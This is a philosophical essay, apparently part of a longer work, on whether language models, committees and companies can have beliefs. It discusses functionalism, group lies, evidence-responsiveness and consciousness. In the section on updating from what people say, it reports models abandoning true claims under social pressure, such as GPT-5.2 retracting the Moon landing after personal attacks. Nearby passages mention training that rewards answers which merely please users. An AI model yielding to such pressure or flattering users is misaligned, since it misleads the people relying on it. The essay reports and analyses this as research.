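Ann's and Ben's instances disagree because they received different reports. Smolin and Wilder, whose main experiment inferred a model's degree of belief from its replies, also tested whether instances with the same evidence come to differ. They gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 cases from medicine, Werewolf and social science, and asked them to reason about each case, such as how likely a player was to be the werewolf. They collected five separate pieces of reasoning per case, then made several copies of each piece and asked the model to give a probability after each copy. The request for reasoning did not ask for a number, so the model was not simply repeating one already in the text.

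About half of the variation within a case was associated with which piece of reasoning the copies shared. If reasoning made no difference, copies that shared a piece of reasoning would agree no more closely than copies that did not. Suppose that two copies continuing one piece of reasoning gave probabilities of 30% and 50%, and two continuing another gave 50% and 70%. The squared differences from the overall average of 50% add up to 800. If every copy had instead given its pair's average, 40% or 60%, the total would be 400, so differences between the pairs account for half of the variation.

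Smolin and Wilder also asked their sixteen questions after each piece of reasoning. They could usually predict a branch's answers to some extent from another branch's answers about the same case, but that branch's other answers were generally better evidence, and sometimes much better. A model's training therefore gives its instances similar starting views, which can diverge as each instance reasons. This supports attributing the resulting degree of belief to the instance, at least for predicting what it will do next. Similarity between branches does not show that they are one believer, since two doctors with the same training may also make similar judgements about a patient.

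The experiment makes threads hard to count. Before the split there is one stretch of reasoning, and afterwards each copy is its successor by Chalmers's definition. We could say that one believer has become several, or that there were several threads all along that shared their beginning. Functionalism does not seem to settle which description is right, but it gives a reason to treat the copies separately after the split, because one copy's conclusions no longer affect the others.

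### Two committees with the same members

Two groups can share their parts more completely than two conversations do. A functionalist argument against interpretivism about groups starts with a philosophy department that fills its committees by drawing names from an urn, putting the names back after each draw. By chance, the same five people end up on the teaching committee and the public engagement committee. The argument assumes that each committee consists only of its members, and that a group's outward behaviour is whatever its members do to things outside the group.

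The two committees then behave identically. If the members email their colleagues a text about teaching methods, both committees have sent it. The interpretivist can usually still tell which committee intended to send it, for example from the teaching committee's signature on the email. If the teaching committee secretly hides alarm clocks around the department as a prank, there is no signature, but she can appeal to dispositions, since the members would say which committee was responsible if the head of department demanded an explanation.

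A final version removes these dispositions. A university rule lets each committee dissolve itself or the other just by intending to. At a joint meeting, the members agree to toss a coin. If it lands heads, each committee will intend to dissolve itself, and if it lands tails, each will intend to dissolve the other. The coin lands heads, and both committees cease to exist immediately. Neither committee could have revealed its intention before the toss, and neither exists to reveal it afterwards. Their outward behaviour would have been the same if the coin had landed tails. Yet the members know what each committee intended because they saw the coin.

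The two committees were different groups, because the teaching committee had duties that the other did not, so the interpretivist would be wrong to say that there was only one group. If she says that there is no fact about which committee intended what, she has to explain why all five members give the same answer and can cite the coin toss in support. She might deny that the committees had intentions at all, but they were ordinary committees that had behaved rationally and communicated intelligibly, and a rule that excluded them would exclude many other groups. Her remaining option is to count the members' discussion as part of the groups' behaviour, but then her view would hardly differ from functionalism.

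These answers are persuasive about intentions but do not carry over directly to belief. A committee can form an intention by tossing a coin. But if it tossed a coin to decide whether the boiler was safe, the resulting view would not depend on any evidence about the boiler and would be a poor candidate for a belief. An interpretivist about belief could therefore accept that intentions depend on inner workings and still ask for a case in which two committees differ in belief without differing in any disposition they could reveal.

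The functionalist also needs to explain what makes a state belong to one committee and not the other. The functional role of an intention cannot simply include the members' awareness of which committee is meeting, because the same account of intention has to apply to individual people, who have no members. A possible solution is to require a causal link between the intention and the agent's representation of itself. The members' understanding of which committee's business they are discussing could provide that link in the committees, and a brain state could provide it in a person.

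Two committees with the same five members resemble Ann's and Ben's conversations running on one chip. In both cases, the same parts can support two sets of states, and we separate the sets by finding out which states affect one another. The committees' views are harder to separate. If the members hear at a teaching meeting that a lecture hall is freezing, they will still know it when they choose a venue for a public talk, whereas Ben's mention of a gas leak cannot ordinarily influence the model's advice to Ann.

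### Believers made of believers

In 1967, Putnam excluded swarms of bees by requiring that an organism capable of feeling pain not be divisible into parts that each have the kind of functional organisation needed to feel pain. A corresponding condition for belief would be that no believer can be divided into parts that are themselves believers. This would rule out every committee and company run by people as a believer, whatever its procedures.

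The condition has an odd consequence for a functionalist. Suppose the village hall committee votes on the evidence, records its views and acts on them, but lacks beliefs only because its three members have beliefs. If we replaced the members with machines that voted in the same way but were too simple to believe anything, the condition would no longer exclude the committee. The committee could then believe that the boiler was unsafe, even though its states would affect one another and its actions just as they did before.

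Block's story of the colonist whose body came to consist of tiny crewed spaceships raises the same problem for an individual. So the condition looks like a way to avoid an unwelcome result about swarms rather than a consequence of what pain or belief does. A functionalist who wants to exclude some swarms can instead point out that those swarms lack states that combine information with goals as beliefs do. If a swarm did have such states, she would need another reason to exclude it.

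Even without Putnam's condition, it may be unclear whether a closely connected group is one subject or many. In 2023 Eric Schwitzgebel and Sophie Nelson discussed a mind modelled on one in Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*, where a single artificial intelligence has many human bodies. Their version lies between a group of individuals in constant communication and a single mind spread over several places. They argue that it may have no definite number of subjects, and that there may be no clear answer to whether a message between bodies is communication between minds or a process within one mind.

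Their argument concerns persons and conscious subjects, but believers can also share information to different degrees. Suppose three instances of a language model organise the reopening of the hall, with one handling the heating, another bookings and the third publicity. If they exchange only a short message each evening, they look like three colleagues. If each immediately receives everything the others read or conclude, there is much less reason to count three sets of beliefs. Between these extremes, functionalism may give no exact number of believers, even if we know every causal connection.

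Birch argues that the character a user talks to cannot have a continuous mind because several instances may take part in producing it. Keeling and Street (2026) reply in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that such a character could be a real pattern in the conversation, with beliefs and other mental states, even when its processing is spread over several instances. We would still need to find out whether information that reached one instance was available to the others when it mattered.

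The three instances organising the reopening could meet that requirement by sharing a file of notes. The heating instance reads about the gas leak and writes in the file that the boiler is unsafe. The bookings instance reads the note and cancels Saturday's event, and the publicity instance takes down the posters. The three instances then use the note much as committee members use minutes. If the bookings and publicity instances never opened the file, the event would go ahead, and only the heating instance would be a candidate for believing that the boiler was unsafe.

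## Whether belief requires answerability to truth and evidence

Suppose the village hall holds a safety drill, and the caretaker writes "boiler unsafe" in the log. One member of staff drafts a cancellation notice and another shuts off the gas, as they would if they believed the note. But nobody examines the boiler, and an engineer's report that it works perfectly would not end the drill. The staff treat the note as true without believing it.

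Many philosophers explain the difference by saying that belief aims at truth, an idea that goes back to Bernard Williams in 1973. Ann can imagine that snow is black without error, but if she believes it, something is wrong with her belief. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, this aim is also supposed to explain why people can't simply decide to believe something, and why it sounds absurd to say "I believe that it is raining, but it is not raining". Replacing "believe" with "assume" removes the absurdity.

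This idea threatens the first premise of the argument for non-human believers. If being answerable to truth involves more than having certain causes and effects, a system could have states that play the whole functional role of belief and still not believe anything.

### Having, following and recognising a standard

The objection can take three forms:

- **Standard:** a belief is correct if and only if it is true.
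- **Ability:** a believer must be able to follow this standard, by forming and revising beliefs in response to evidence.
- **Recognition:** a believer must recognise the standard, and so understand that her beliefs can be mistaken and that she may have to defend them.

Being capable of being false, being able to correct mistakes, and understanding that beliefs ought to be true are different requirements. A sentence in a book meets only the first. A dog that runs to an empty bowl can correct its mistake, though it probably has no idea that beliefs ought to be true.

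In *Doxastic Deliberation*, Shah and Velleman (2005) defend the standard and a weak form of the ability requirement. They point out that assumptions, like beliefs, dispose people to act as if something were true. But people keep an assumption for as long as it is useful, whereas they form and revise beliefs in response to evidence, which Shah and Velleman call regulation for truth.

They argue that the standard is a separate matter, because how an attitude is regulated does not settle how it ought to turn out. Their evidence is a feature of deliberation that they call transparency. If Ann asks herself whether to believe that the boiler is safe, her question immediately gives way to whether the boiler is safe. If she asks whether to assume that it is safe while she plans an event, the state of the boiler doesn't settle her question.

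Shah and Velleman argue that regulation for truth cannot explain why only the truth counts when Ann deliberates about what to believe. Wishful thinking sometimes influences what people believe, and regulation weak enough to allow this would also allow Ann to weigh the truth against other considerations, such as how much happier she would be if she thought the boiler was safe. Strong regulation would explain why she doesn't, but it would also imply that wishful beliefs are not beliefs at all. Shah and Velleman conclude that the concept of belief includes the standard of truth, so anyone who asks whether to believe something is already applying that standard. They don't require every believer to apply it, because perception and wishful thinking can produce beliefs in people who are not using the concept.

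A functionalist can easily add regulation for truth to the role of a belief. The toy theory of rain and umbrellas would need a further clause, that evidence of clear skies tends to remove the belief that it is raining. This also answers the common complaint that functional properties cannot separate belief from acceptance. The complaint is based on the fact that both lead people to act as if something were true, but a functional role includes causes as well as effects on behaviour.

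A functionalist could also include much of the recognition requirement in the role of belief. Someone who recognises that her beliefs can be mistaken tends to look for reasons when others challenge her, and to withdraw a claim when she finds none. These are causal relations between her states, what she hears and what she does. But a functionalist who makes them part of the role of every belief will probably have to deny that dogs and babies believe anything.

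The standard is harder to include, because how a state ought to be can't be read off a list of its causes and effects. A teleological account could supply a standard from the state's history, as it does for hearts. Otherwise, the functionalist can say that the standard applies to whatever plays the role. If a company believes that its product is safe and the product is dangerous, the company is mistaken. On Shah and Velleman's view, anyone who classifies the company's state as a belief has to judge it by this standard. But that requirement applies to the person classifying the state, so it adds no further test that the company might fail.

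Other philosophers locate the standard in the nature of belief rather than the concept, and compare it to the rules of chess. Pushing a piece of wood across a board is a chess move only if the rules of chess can assess it. On this view, a state might not be subject to the standard, and so not be a belief. But the comparison also suggests that little is required for the standard to apply. A chess program's moves can be legal or illegal even though the program doesn't recognise any rules. An objector could reply that the rules apply only because people use the program to play chess. If such use is enough, however, people's use of chatbots to find things out might make the standard of truth apply to a chatbot's states.

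### Davidson and Brandom

Donald Davidson held that we can only attribute beliefs to a creature whose beliefs mostly fit together. If Ann says that the boiler is leaking gas but also lights a match beside it, tells the fire brigade that it has no boiler and orders spare parts for it, we no longer know what to say she believes. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, starts from a similar idea, that an agent believes what it ought to believe given its purposes, information and capabilities. He cites a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage that makes part of this precise. If an agent's preferences are coherent enough, it acts as if it always chose the act a with the highest value of

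Σ P(s) · u(a, s)

Here P(s) is the probability of each possible state of the world s, and u(a, s) is how good the result of act a would be in that state. We can then call P the agent's degrees of belief. This coherence is a pattern in the agent's choices, so a functionalist can include it in belief's functional role, provided she allows that people are not perfectly coherent.

In 1982 Davidson made a stronger claim, that nothing can have beliefs unless it has the concept of belief. Suppose a man thinks there is a coin in his pocket, empties it and is surprised to find nothing. Davidson thought that such surprise requires the man to notice a contrast between what he had believed and how things are. He also thought that creatures come to grasp this contrast only through language, when two of them respond to the same object and to each other's responses. Since dogs lack language, his view implies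 that they have no beliefs, which many people take as a reason to reject it. A dog that finds its bowl empty might simply stop expecting food and search elsewhere, without thinking about its earlier expectation.

Davidson's condition gives an odd result for language models. Unlike dogs, they can discuss mistakes fluently, but a chatbot that only exchanges text with its user is not responding to an object that both perceive.

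Robert Brandom puts more weight on what people owe each other. When Ann asserts that the boiler is dangerous, she commits herself to what follows from it, for instance that the hall should stay closed. Others can ask for her reasons and stop relying on her word if she has none. Brandom contrasts such a speaker with a parrot trained to say "red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as a person, but it doesn't treat something's being red as a reason to conclude that it is coloured or to deny that it is green.

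The inferential part of Brandom's account is close to functionalism, since it concerns which claims lead to which others. The social part is different, because whether Ann is committed depends partly on how other people treat her. Companies meet this social condition well, because customers, auditors and courts hold them to what they have said, and their records let them reply. Philosophers disagree about language models. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that they already take part in the practice of giving and asking for reasons and are sensitive to its norms. Sambrotta's (2026) *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"* discusses an article that denies that current models genuinely understand language.

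Researchers may be able to test whether a system has commitments of its own. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues that AI systems can be accountable if they are strongly enough committed to the relevant norms, which may be ethical, rational or conventional. He proposes testing whether a system can keep performing well at a goal, within its resources, by making appropriate changes of its own. He is writing about responsibility for actions, but the same test could apply to a commitment to truth. A chatbot that passes the test for pleasing users might still fail it for getting things right.

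### Whether groups only accept things

Wray (2001), in *Collective belief and acceptance*, argues that the views groups adopt by joint commitment are acceptances, not beliefs. A group adopts such a view as a means to its goals. If we mistake these views for beliefs, Wray warns, groups will look irrational because they will seem to change their minds for irrelevant reasons.

The case for calling a group's views acceptances rather than beliefs rests on three differences. People cannot believe things at will, but a committee can adopt a view by deciding to. Belief responds to evidence, whereas a committee may have practical reasons for its view. Suppose the members of a hiring committee each prefer a different candidate but all rank Alice second. They may settle on the view that Alice is the best candidate just to avoid a quarrel. Finally, acceptance, unlike belief, can be limited to one context.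 A barrister may treat her client as innocent in court but not when deciding whether to lend him her car. L. Jonathan Cohen also thought that organisations accept premises but do not have beliefs.

Gilbert replied in *Belief and acceptance as features of groups* (2002), arguing in part that philosophers who study only individuals and conclude that belief is never voluntary have already decided that individuals set the standard for groups. Critics have answered that someone who thinks groups are different should explain why. Gilbert also argues in the same paper that the term "collective acceptance" better fits something else. For example, a committee that thinks bookings will fall may agree to assume, for one budget exercise, that they will double, and this assumption is plainly different from the committee's view.

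For a functionalist, the committee's decision need not prevent the resulting view from being a belief. If evidence about the boiler changes how the members vote, and their votes change the minutes, then the evidence affects the recorded view through the decision. The view is harder to count as a belief when the votes depend on the group's goals instead of the evidence. Similarly, a company's view is confined to one context if it appears only in advertisements. If the same view affects what the company buys, designs and insures, it is hard to name a context in which the company doesn't rely on it, because all of a company's activities are part of its business.

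### Group lies and bullshit

Jennifer Lackey objected in 2020 that Gilbert's joint commitment account doesn't distinguish a group's beliefs from its lies. For example, the directors of a tobacco company might all believe that smoking is addictive and dangerous. To protect their profits, they might still openly agree that the company's position is that it is neither, and publish this in their advertising. They would meet Gilbert's conditions, so the company would count as believing its own lie. According to a post on Oxford University Press's blog, a good account of group belief should distinguish a group that states its belief from a group that lies.

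In another of Lackey's examples, the managers of an oil company agree that the chemicals they are spraying on a spill are safe. They don't know whether this is true and don't care, because they only want to protect the company's reputation. Philosophers call such disregard for the truth bullshit. Again the joint commitment account implies that the company believes what it says.

A defender might suggest that the tobacco company first commits itself to the truth about smoking and then separately agrees to deny it. Lackey replies that the directors could agree on the falsehood directly. The suggestion is even less plausible for the oil company, whose managers had no earlier view about the chemicals. Lackey also doubts that adding a condition about truth would help. People form real beliefs through wishful thinking without much regard for the evidence, so a condition strict enough to exclude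 lies might also exclude some beliefs.

An amended version of the account, published in 2022, places the condition on what members think of their procedure. A group believes that p if and only if the members with authority to settle its views are jointly committed to believing that p as a body, and each of them believes that the procedure they used was reliable, meaning likely to produce a true result on that occasion. Reliability depends on the information that goes into the procedure as well as how the group combines it. After a drunken dinner, for example, the members may trust majority voting in general but not the votes they have just cast.

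The tobacco and oil companies fail the condition because their directors know they were not trying to find the truth. The hiring committee meets it if its members think a vote is a good way to identify the best candidate, but not if they vote only to avoid conflict. Wishful groups can also meet it, since their members may wrongly trust a bad procedure.

Suppose the tobacco directors want a more respectable way to deceive the public, so they agree to defer to a distinguished academic who doubts that smoking causes heart disease. They may consider him reliable in general, but if they think their own evidence outweighs his opinion on this subject, they don't consider the procedure reliable on this occasion, and the company is still lying. If he really persuades them that his judgement is better, the company's view is sincere.

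The amended account also answers the charge that group belief is voluntary. Directors can choose a procedure, but they can't choose to believe that it is reliable, so the group can't believe whatever it likes. It still has indirect control over its beliefs, as a person does. Ann can make herself believe that the light is on by switching it on. Someone whose friends all became vegetarians after reading a certain book can decide to read it, expecting to be persuaded too, but he can't then simply decide to disagree with it. A group can also decline to form any view after its members have studied the evidence, which people usually can't do. The defender replies that if someone learned to block beliefs before they formed, the ones she didn't block would still be beliefs.

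A drawback of the amendment is that groups would rarely believe what every member denies. Members who trust a procedure are under rational pressure to accept its results, so the chemists and doctors of the water company would have good reason to change their minds and conclude that the children are in danger. They could still resist the conclusion, perhaps because they suspect bad luck on this occasion. The account is also stricter about dishonest voting. When Ann votes against her own opinion to keep her pay rise, she knows that a false vote has decided whether the company considers the danger serious. She cannot think that the procedure was reliable, so the company's view is not a belief.

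This condition excludes deliberate deception, but members could sincerely trust a procedure that ignores new evidence. Suppose a board once held an honest inquiry into whether its product was safe, but has filed every later complaint without reading it. The members might all still trust the inquiry. To find out whether the company's view still responds to the truth, a functionalist would have to ask whether the complaints could change it.

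### Checking claims against the world

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, holds that a system must be able to respond to evidence to have any beliefs about the world. In his example, Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says Burundi. She gets the same answer from BOT, a simple question-answering program built on a language model. Bob could check his answer in a book or ask someone who has been there, but BOT has no way to compare its answer with anything.

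Shanahan separates the trained model from the larger system that contains it. He thinks it is a category mistake to say that the model itself, which only predicts text, has beliefs. He thinks it makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs, but that a simple system like BOT has none. He asks whether we would still want to use the word "belief" once we knew how the system worked, and takes no position on whether there is a deep fact about what it "really" believes.

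Shanahan thought that talk of belief would be more compelling if a program regularly consulted Wikipedia and corrected its predictions accordingly. He was more cautious about models that describe images, because a model might label a picture "dog" because it contains a kennel, and most such models did not check their guesses and learn from the result. In a robot called SayCan, a language model proposed actions such as finding a sponge, and a separate perceptual module assessed whether each action was possible. The robot interacted with the world, but it did very little with language.

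Many current systems meet more of Shanahan's condition than BOT does. An assistant that can search the web, run code and examine photographs can check some of its own claims. When a coding agent runs a test, the result depends on what the program does, not on what people tend to write about such programs. If the test fails and the agent repairs the code, it has responded to evidence from outside its training text. The weights usually stay the same, but this matters less if the believer is the instance, whose activations do change. People who cannot form new lasting memories can also respond to evidence during a conversation.

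Shanahan is also cautious because he thinks our talk of belief depends on mutual understanding, which comes from our common evolutionary heritage. In his view, AI systems lack this background, and tools and cameras would not supply it. But this reason would also count against attributing beliefs to Block's Martians, who share no ancestors with us, even if they argued with us about evidence and often turned out to be right.

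### Updating from what people say

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reply to Shanahan that many people are dogmatic and update badly, yet still have beliefs. They also argue that ChatGPT can update well. They told it about a bag of 1,000 marbles, of which 999 were large and red and one was small and blue. ChatGPT was 99.9% confident that a marble drawn at random would be red. They then told it that the marble was small, and its confidence fell to 0%. This is what Bayes' rule requires:

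P(red | small) = P(small | red) × P(red) / P(small) = 0 × 0.999 / 0.001 = 0

A sceptic may object that the model received only more text and never encountered a marble. Cappelen and Dever answer that being told something is a way to learn about the world, and that people's contact with marbles is also indirect, through their eyes and hands. Another objection is that people can check one source against another, for instance by touching what they seem to see. Cappelen and Dever reply that someone who has only testimony can still check it against further testimony. They are not functionalists, but a functionalist can use these replies.

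The marble example is less persuasive than the replies. ChatGPT would presumably have given the same answers if the user had introduced the bag as part of a story. The exchange therefore shows that the model can work out the consequences of what it is told, but not that it believes it. A better test would give the model conflicting or misleading information about something its later answers depend on.

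Tests of this kind have had mixed results. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models answered accurately and confidently when given true evidence, but responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence. Irrelevant evidence made them less confident, although by Bayes' rule it should have made no difference. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, asked Llama-3.1-70B for 1,084 judgements in a two-player poker game. Its answers were slightly closer to probabilities calculated from the cards alone than to ones that also accounted for the opponent's actions. Llama-3.1-70B is an older model, and Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning models could follow Bayes' rule closely in tests involving invented proteins.

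Social pressure may be a more serious problem than arithmetic. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) reports that newer models hold on to their central commitments better than older ones, but that all of them eventually give some up under pressure in conversation. In one test, researchers gave GPT-5.2 a friendly personality and challenged its claim that the Apollo Moon landing happened, using philosophical arguments and personal attacks. It eventually withdrew the claim. Long texts can also shift a model's views. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) reports that Grok-4 changed its stance on more than a quarter of political questions after taking in 80,000 words of conservative political philosophy. A person might also change her politics after so much reading, so this shift alone doesn't show that the model disregards reasons. Withdrawing the Moon landing claim because of personal attacks is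 harder to defend, since such attacks aren't evidence about whether the landing happened.

### The argument from norms of belief

Hernandez Flowerman argues that, given their structure, language models cannot have beliefs on some commonly accepted views of belief. She sorts these views into three groups. Some philosophers deny that belief has any norms. Others, whom she calls mere constitutivists, accept a norm, but only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense. Normativists think the norm is more substantial. She concludes that models cannot believe or intend anything if either constitutivism or normativism is correct.

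Her conclusion about mere constitutivism is more surprising. If the norm is only part of the concept of belief, we can apply it to a model's states as easily as to a dog's, by calling them incorrect when they are false. To exclude models, we would need another premise about their structure, for example that a system built to predict text cannot regulate any of its states for truth. That claim is partly empirical, and experiments on updating and on models' internal representations can count for or against it. Normativists may require more, such as that the believer recognise the norm, but then they have to explain how animals and babies can believe things, or accept that they can't.

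Cappelen and Dever offer one reason to think that models can aim at truth. Like Goldstein and Levinstein, they compare training to natural selection, and they argue that training can give a model aims. The people who wrote the training text mostly intended to say true things, so a network that learned to produce similar text could acquire that aim from them. The philosopher Emma Borg has argued instead that the norm for a model's output is plausibility. Models state falsehoods alongside truths and invent evidence for both. Cappelen and Dever answer that humans also talk a lot of nonsense and can still aim at truth.

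Their comparison with selection does not answer Borg's point, because training can also reward common errors and answers that merely please users. But when developers reward a model for writing code that passes a test, the model will usually score lower if it is mistaken about what the code does. A model might therefore have some states that aim at truth about computer programs and others that aim only at agreement with users.

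### A stubborn believer and a careless company

Not every belief has to respond properly to evidence. The caretaker of a village hall, Walter, might insist that the boiler is safe even though three engineers have told him that it leaks. He says that the first wanted to sell him a new one, the second was too young, and the third copied the second. He lets his grandchildren play beside it. Walter clearly believes that the boiler is safe, although he doesn't respond properly to the evidence that it isn't.

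Walter is not a counterexample to Shanahan, however, because Shanahan requires only a general background ability to update. Walter has that ability, since he changes his mind about the weather and the price of gas, and even his excuses respond to what the engineers say. He also recognises the standard, since he tries to show that the engineers are wrong.

We can apply the same tests to a company that makes phone chargers. The company has recorded that its chargers are safe, but its warranty data show that some catch fire. Whether the company believes the chargers are safe depends on why it ignores the data and on whether the recorded view affects decisions that customers never see.

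| Why the company ignores its data | How it acts in private | Does it believe the chargers are safe? |
|---|---|---|
| The reports go to an office that has closed | Uses the chargers in its own buildings and would recall them if the reports arrived | Yes, and it is mistaken |
| The board reads the reports and blames careless customers | Uses the chargers in its own buildings and investigates the customers | Yes, much as Walter does |
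| The board accepts the reports but wants to protect sales | Removes the chargers from its buildings and saves money for lawsuits | No, it is lying |
| The board adopted "safe" as a slogan and never asked whether it was true | Relies on the slogan in advertisements, but has no settled practice elsewhere | No |

A functionalist can therefore distinguish beliefs from lies without asking what the directors think of their procedure, although their opinions will often be good evidence. The hardest case is a variant of the last one, in which engineers come to rely on the slogan when they design new products, so that it guides much of what the company does, as Walter's belief guides him. If no report of a fire could lead anyone to reconsider the slogan, it would still lack the causes that a belief should have. But if a bad enough fire would make the engineers check it, the slogan would have begun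 to work as a belief, even though the company first adopted it to increase sales.

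## Whether belief requires consciousness

Suppose the charger company's view that its chargers are safe plays the whole functional role of a belief. The company may still never feel sure of anything. Its directors and engineers have feelings, but many philosophers who defend group beliefs doubt that a company has any of its own. A language model may also lack feelings. If belief requires feeling and both lack it, neither believes anything, even if its states play the whole functional role.

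A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with a headache. Block distinguishes this from access consciousness, which a state has if its content is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. A functionalist can easily make access part of the role of belief. Phenomenal consciousness is harder to include, because a system such as the China brain might have states with all the right causes and effects and feel nothing.

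### Aboutness and experience

Some philosophers argue that no state is really about anything unless it is connected to experience. Others accept that unconscious states can represent things, and argue only that belief requires something more. The first claim, if true, would rule out much more than belief. For example, the state Othello-GPT uses to track a black square would not really be about the square.

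John Searle argued in 1992 that belief requires consciousness, and *Consciousness, belief, and the group mind hypothesis* (Overgaard and Salice, 2019) summarises his argument. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly but not that Clark Kent can, although they are the same man. Her belief is about him under one aspect and not another, a feature Searle calls aspectual shape. He holds that only consciousness can explain how mental states come to have this feature. A group with no consciousness of its own would therefore have no beliefs.

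But differences in role can explain much of this. Suppose the village hall committee's minutes describe Hallam Heating as reliable and record that the firm that flooded the kitchen must never work there again. Nobody has noticed that they are the same firm. The secretary invites Hallam to repair the boiler, but would refuse an offer from "the firm that flooded the kitchen". The committee views one firm under two aspects, and each view has its own effects. Searle could reply that the aspects come from the members' conscious understanding of the words. That is plausible for a committee, but it does not show that a difference in role could never be enough in a system without conscious members.

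Uriah Kriegel argued in 2003 that genuine representation is always representation of something for someone, and that this requires consciousness. A functionalist can agree that a representation needs a user. A driverless car's steering system uses a map of the road, so in one sense the map represents the road for the car. Kriegel's argument therefore depends on a richer sense of "for someone", and a functionalist can ask why representation requires it.

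### The argument from endorsement

Overgaard and Salice do not rely on either argument. They can accept that a company has states that represent the world, and still deny that it has beliefs:

1. A subject believes that p only if it endorses p, meaning that it takes p to be true.
2. A subject endorses p only if it is disposed to judge consciously that p.
3. A system without phenomenal consciousness has no such disposition.

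It follows that a system without phenomenal consciousness believes nothing.

They regard the first premise as almost trivial. Endorsing p does not mean approving of the belief that p. Someone may think her fear of a glass viewing platform is foolish and still partly take the platform to be dangerous.

Under the second premise, Ann believes that the boiler is safe only if its being safe would seem true to her in the right circumstances, such as when she is awake, considers the question, and is neither confused nor deceiving herself. She need not be thinking about the boiler whenever she believes this. She also need not be able to say so, since a completely paralysed person can have beliefs. A conscious judgement does not guarantee a lasting belief either. For example, a traveller may judge that her flight leaves at noon, then realise that she knew all along that it leaves at 12.45.

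Repressed beliefs look like counterexamples. A man might behave for years as though his father had disliked him, even if no amount of reflection makes this seem true to him. Overgaard and Salice suggest that repression may hide the disposition to judge without removing it, just as packing inside a glass can stop it from breaking while leaving it fragile. If repression instead removes the disposition whenever he starts to think about his father, they say he has no such belief at those moments. This answer is harder to accept if the repressed view still influences what he does at those moments, for example by making him change the subject.

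Overgaard and Salice defend the second premise partly by elimination. They argue that endorsing something can't just be representing it as true, because the two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. It can't just be drawing conclusions either, because people also draw conclusions from assumptions they hope to refute. They also reject the idea that endorsement is a basic attitude that nothing can explain. The remaining option is to explain endorsement in terms of behaviour, which they reject because of an example from William Alston.

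### The commander's other decisions

A commander has to move his troops without reliable information about the enemy. He assumes that the enemy has taken a nearby hill, and gives the orders that make most sense if it has. He may have no settled view on whether the enemy is there, but Overgaard and Salice say that his behaviour and dispositions may be indistinguishable from those of someone who believes that it is.

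The two are much easier to tell apart if we consider more than the orders. Suppose the commander thinks there is a 40% chance that the enemy is on the hill, and a 20% chance each that it is in the wood, in the village or at the bridge. A second commander is 95% sure that it is on the hill, and divides the other 5% equally among the other three places. Both aim their guns at the hill, but they would differ elsewhere:

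| Situation | Commander who assumes it | Commander who believes it |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague offers an even bet that the enemy is on the hill | Declines, since he would probably lose | Accepts |
| The wood is the best site for a field hospital, provided the enemy is not there | Looks for another site, because the risk is 20% | Uses the wood, because the risk is under 2% |
| Headquarters asks where the enemy is | Reports that he doesn't know | Reports that it is on the hill |
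| Scouts find the hill empty | Adopts another assumption | Asks whether the scouts went to the right hill |

A functionalist can therefore explain why the first commander lacks the belief without mentioning what he feels. His assumption has the wrong effects and the wrong causes. He adopted it because he had to act, not because he had learned where the enemy was.

Overgaard and Salice could change the example so that the first commander matched the second in these and all other situations. But then it would no longer be clear that he lacks the belief. He would stake his money and his hospital on the enemy being on the hill, and would doubt his own scouts before he doubted that. We could add that he never feels convinced, but the two sides dispute whether this matters, so the example cannot settle it.

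The argument by elimination has a similar weakness. It shows that representation, inference and behaviour are each insufficient for belief, but the functional role of belief combines all three with sensitivity to evidence. A student who assumes p in order to refute it draws conclusions from p but doesn't act on them. A carpenter who has measured the lines in the illusion still sees them as unequal, but cuts two boards of equal length.

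Overgaard and Salice also argue that the alternative is close to incoherent. Suppose Ann is alert, her memory is working well, and she considers carefully whether the boiler is safe. If it still never seems true to her that the boiler is safe, it is hard to see how she could take it to be true. They compare her to someone who doesn't like chilli because she never enjoys the taste, even though a pleasure centre in her brain responds to it.

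This argument is persuasive about Ann. She has conscious thoughts, and her beliefs would normally show up among them, so the absence of this one is good evidence that she doesn't hold it. But a company may have no conscious thoughts at all, and then the absence of this one is no particular evidence about its view of the boiler. The comparison with chilli is also weaker than it looks. Enjoyment is itself a feeling, so we should expect liking a taste to require one.

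### Knowing the rules of grammar

Language provides a more difficult example. English speakers can hear that "Many times have I told him" is acceptable and that "My phone is cheaper than the one have you" is not. Something in their minds presumably carries information about when a verb may come before its subject. But an ordinary speaker can't say whether she believes the rule, while a grammarian who has studied the question does believe it.

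Stich argued in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978) that states like the ordinary speaker's help to produce beliefs without being beliefs, because they are neither accessible to consciousness nor inferentially integrated. A state is inferentially integrated if it combines freely with a person's other beliefs. Overgaard and Salice think that only consciousness really matters here, because unconscious states could in principle have a rich network of inferential connections too.

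A functionalist can put more weight on integration. The speaker's hidden rule helps her judge sentences, but it doesn't help her teach a class, correct a textbook or win a bet about grammar. To find out which of Stich's reasons matters, we need a case where only one of them applies.

Declan Smithies has proposed a case that Malmgren discusses in *Beliefs as Dispositions to Make Judgments*. Suppose a woman believes that if a certain rule of grammar holds, Noam Chomsky is mistaken. A hidden representation of the rule combines with this belief and leads her to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, although the rule itself never seems true to her. Smithies thinks that her conclusion is irrational and that the hidden state is not a belief. Malmgren replies that he describes the case in too little detail for us to know whether it is possible. A functionalist also has an easy answer. The woman can't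 report the rule or consider it when she deliberates, so she lacks access to it as well as any feeling about it. The case therefore doesn't show which of the two she would need in order to believe the rule.

In *Belief and consciousness*, Worley (1997) drew a similar distinction between personal and subpersonal content. States in Ann's brain represent the pattern of light falling on her retina, but Ann has no beliefs about that pattern. Worley argued that neither functionalists nor Dennett can draw this distinction without appealing to phenomenal consciousness. She concluded that we should not ascribe beliefs to the computers of the time, or to philosophical zombies, imaginary creatures without any experience. But these brain states also differ from beliefs in their role. They help Ann see the lamp, but she can't combine them with her beliefs about her budget to decide whether to buy a brighter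 one.

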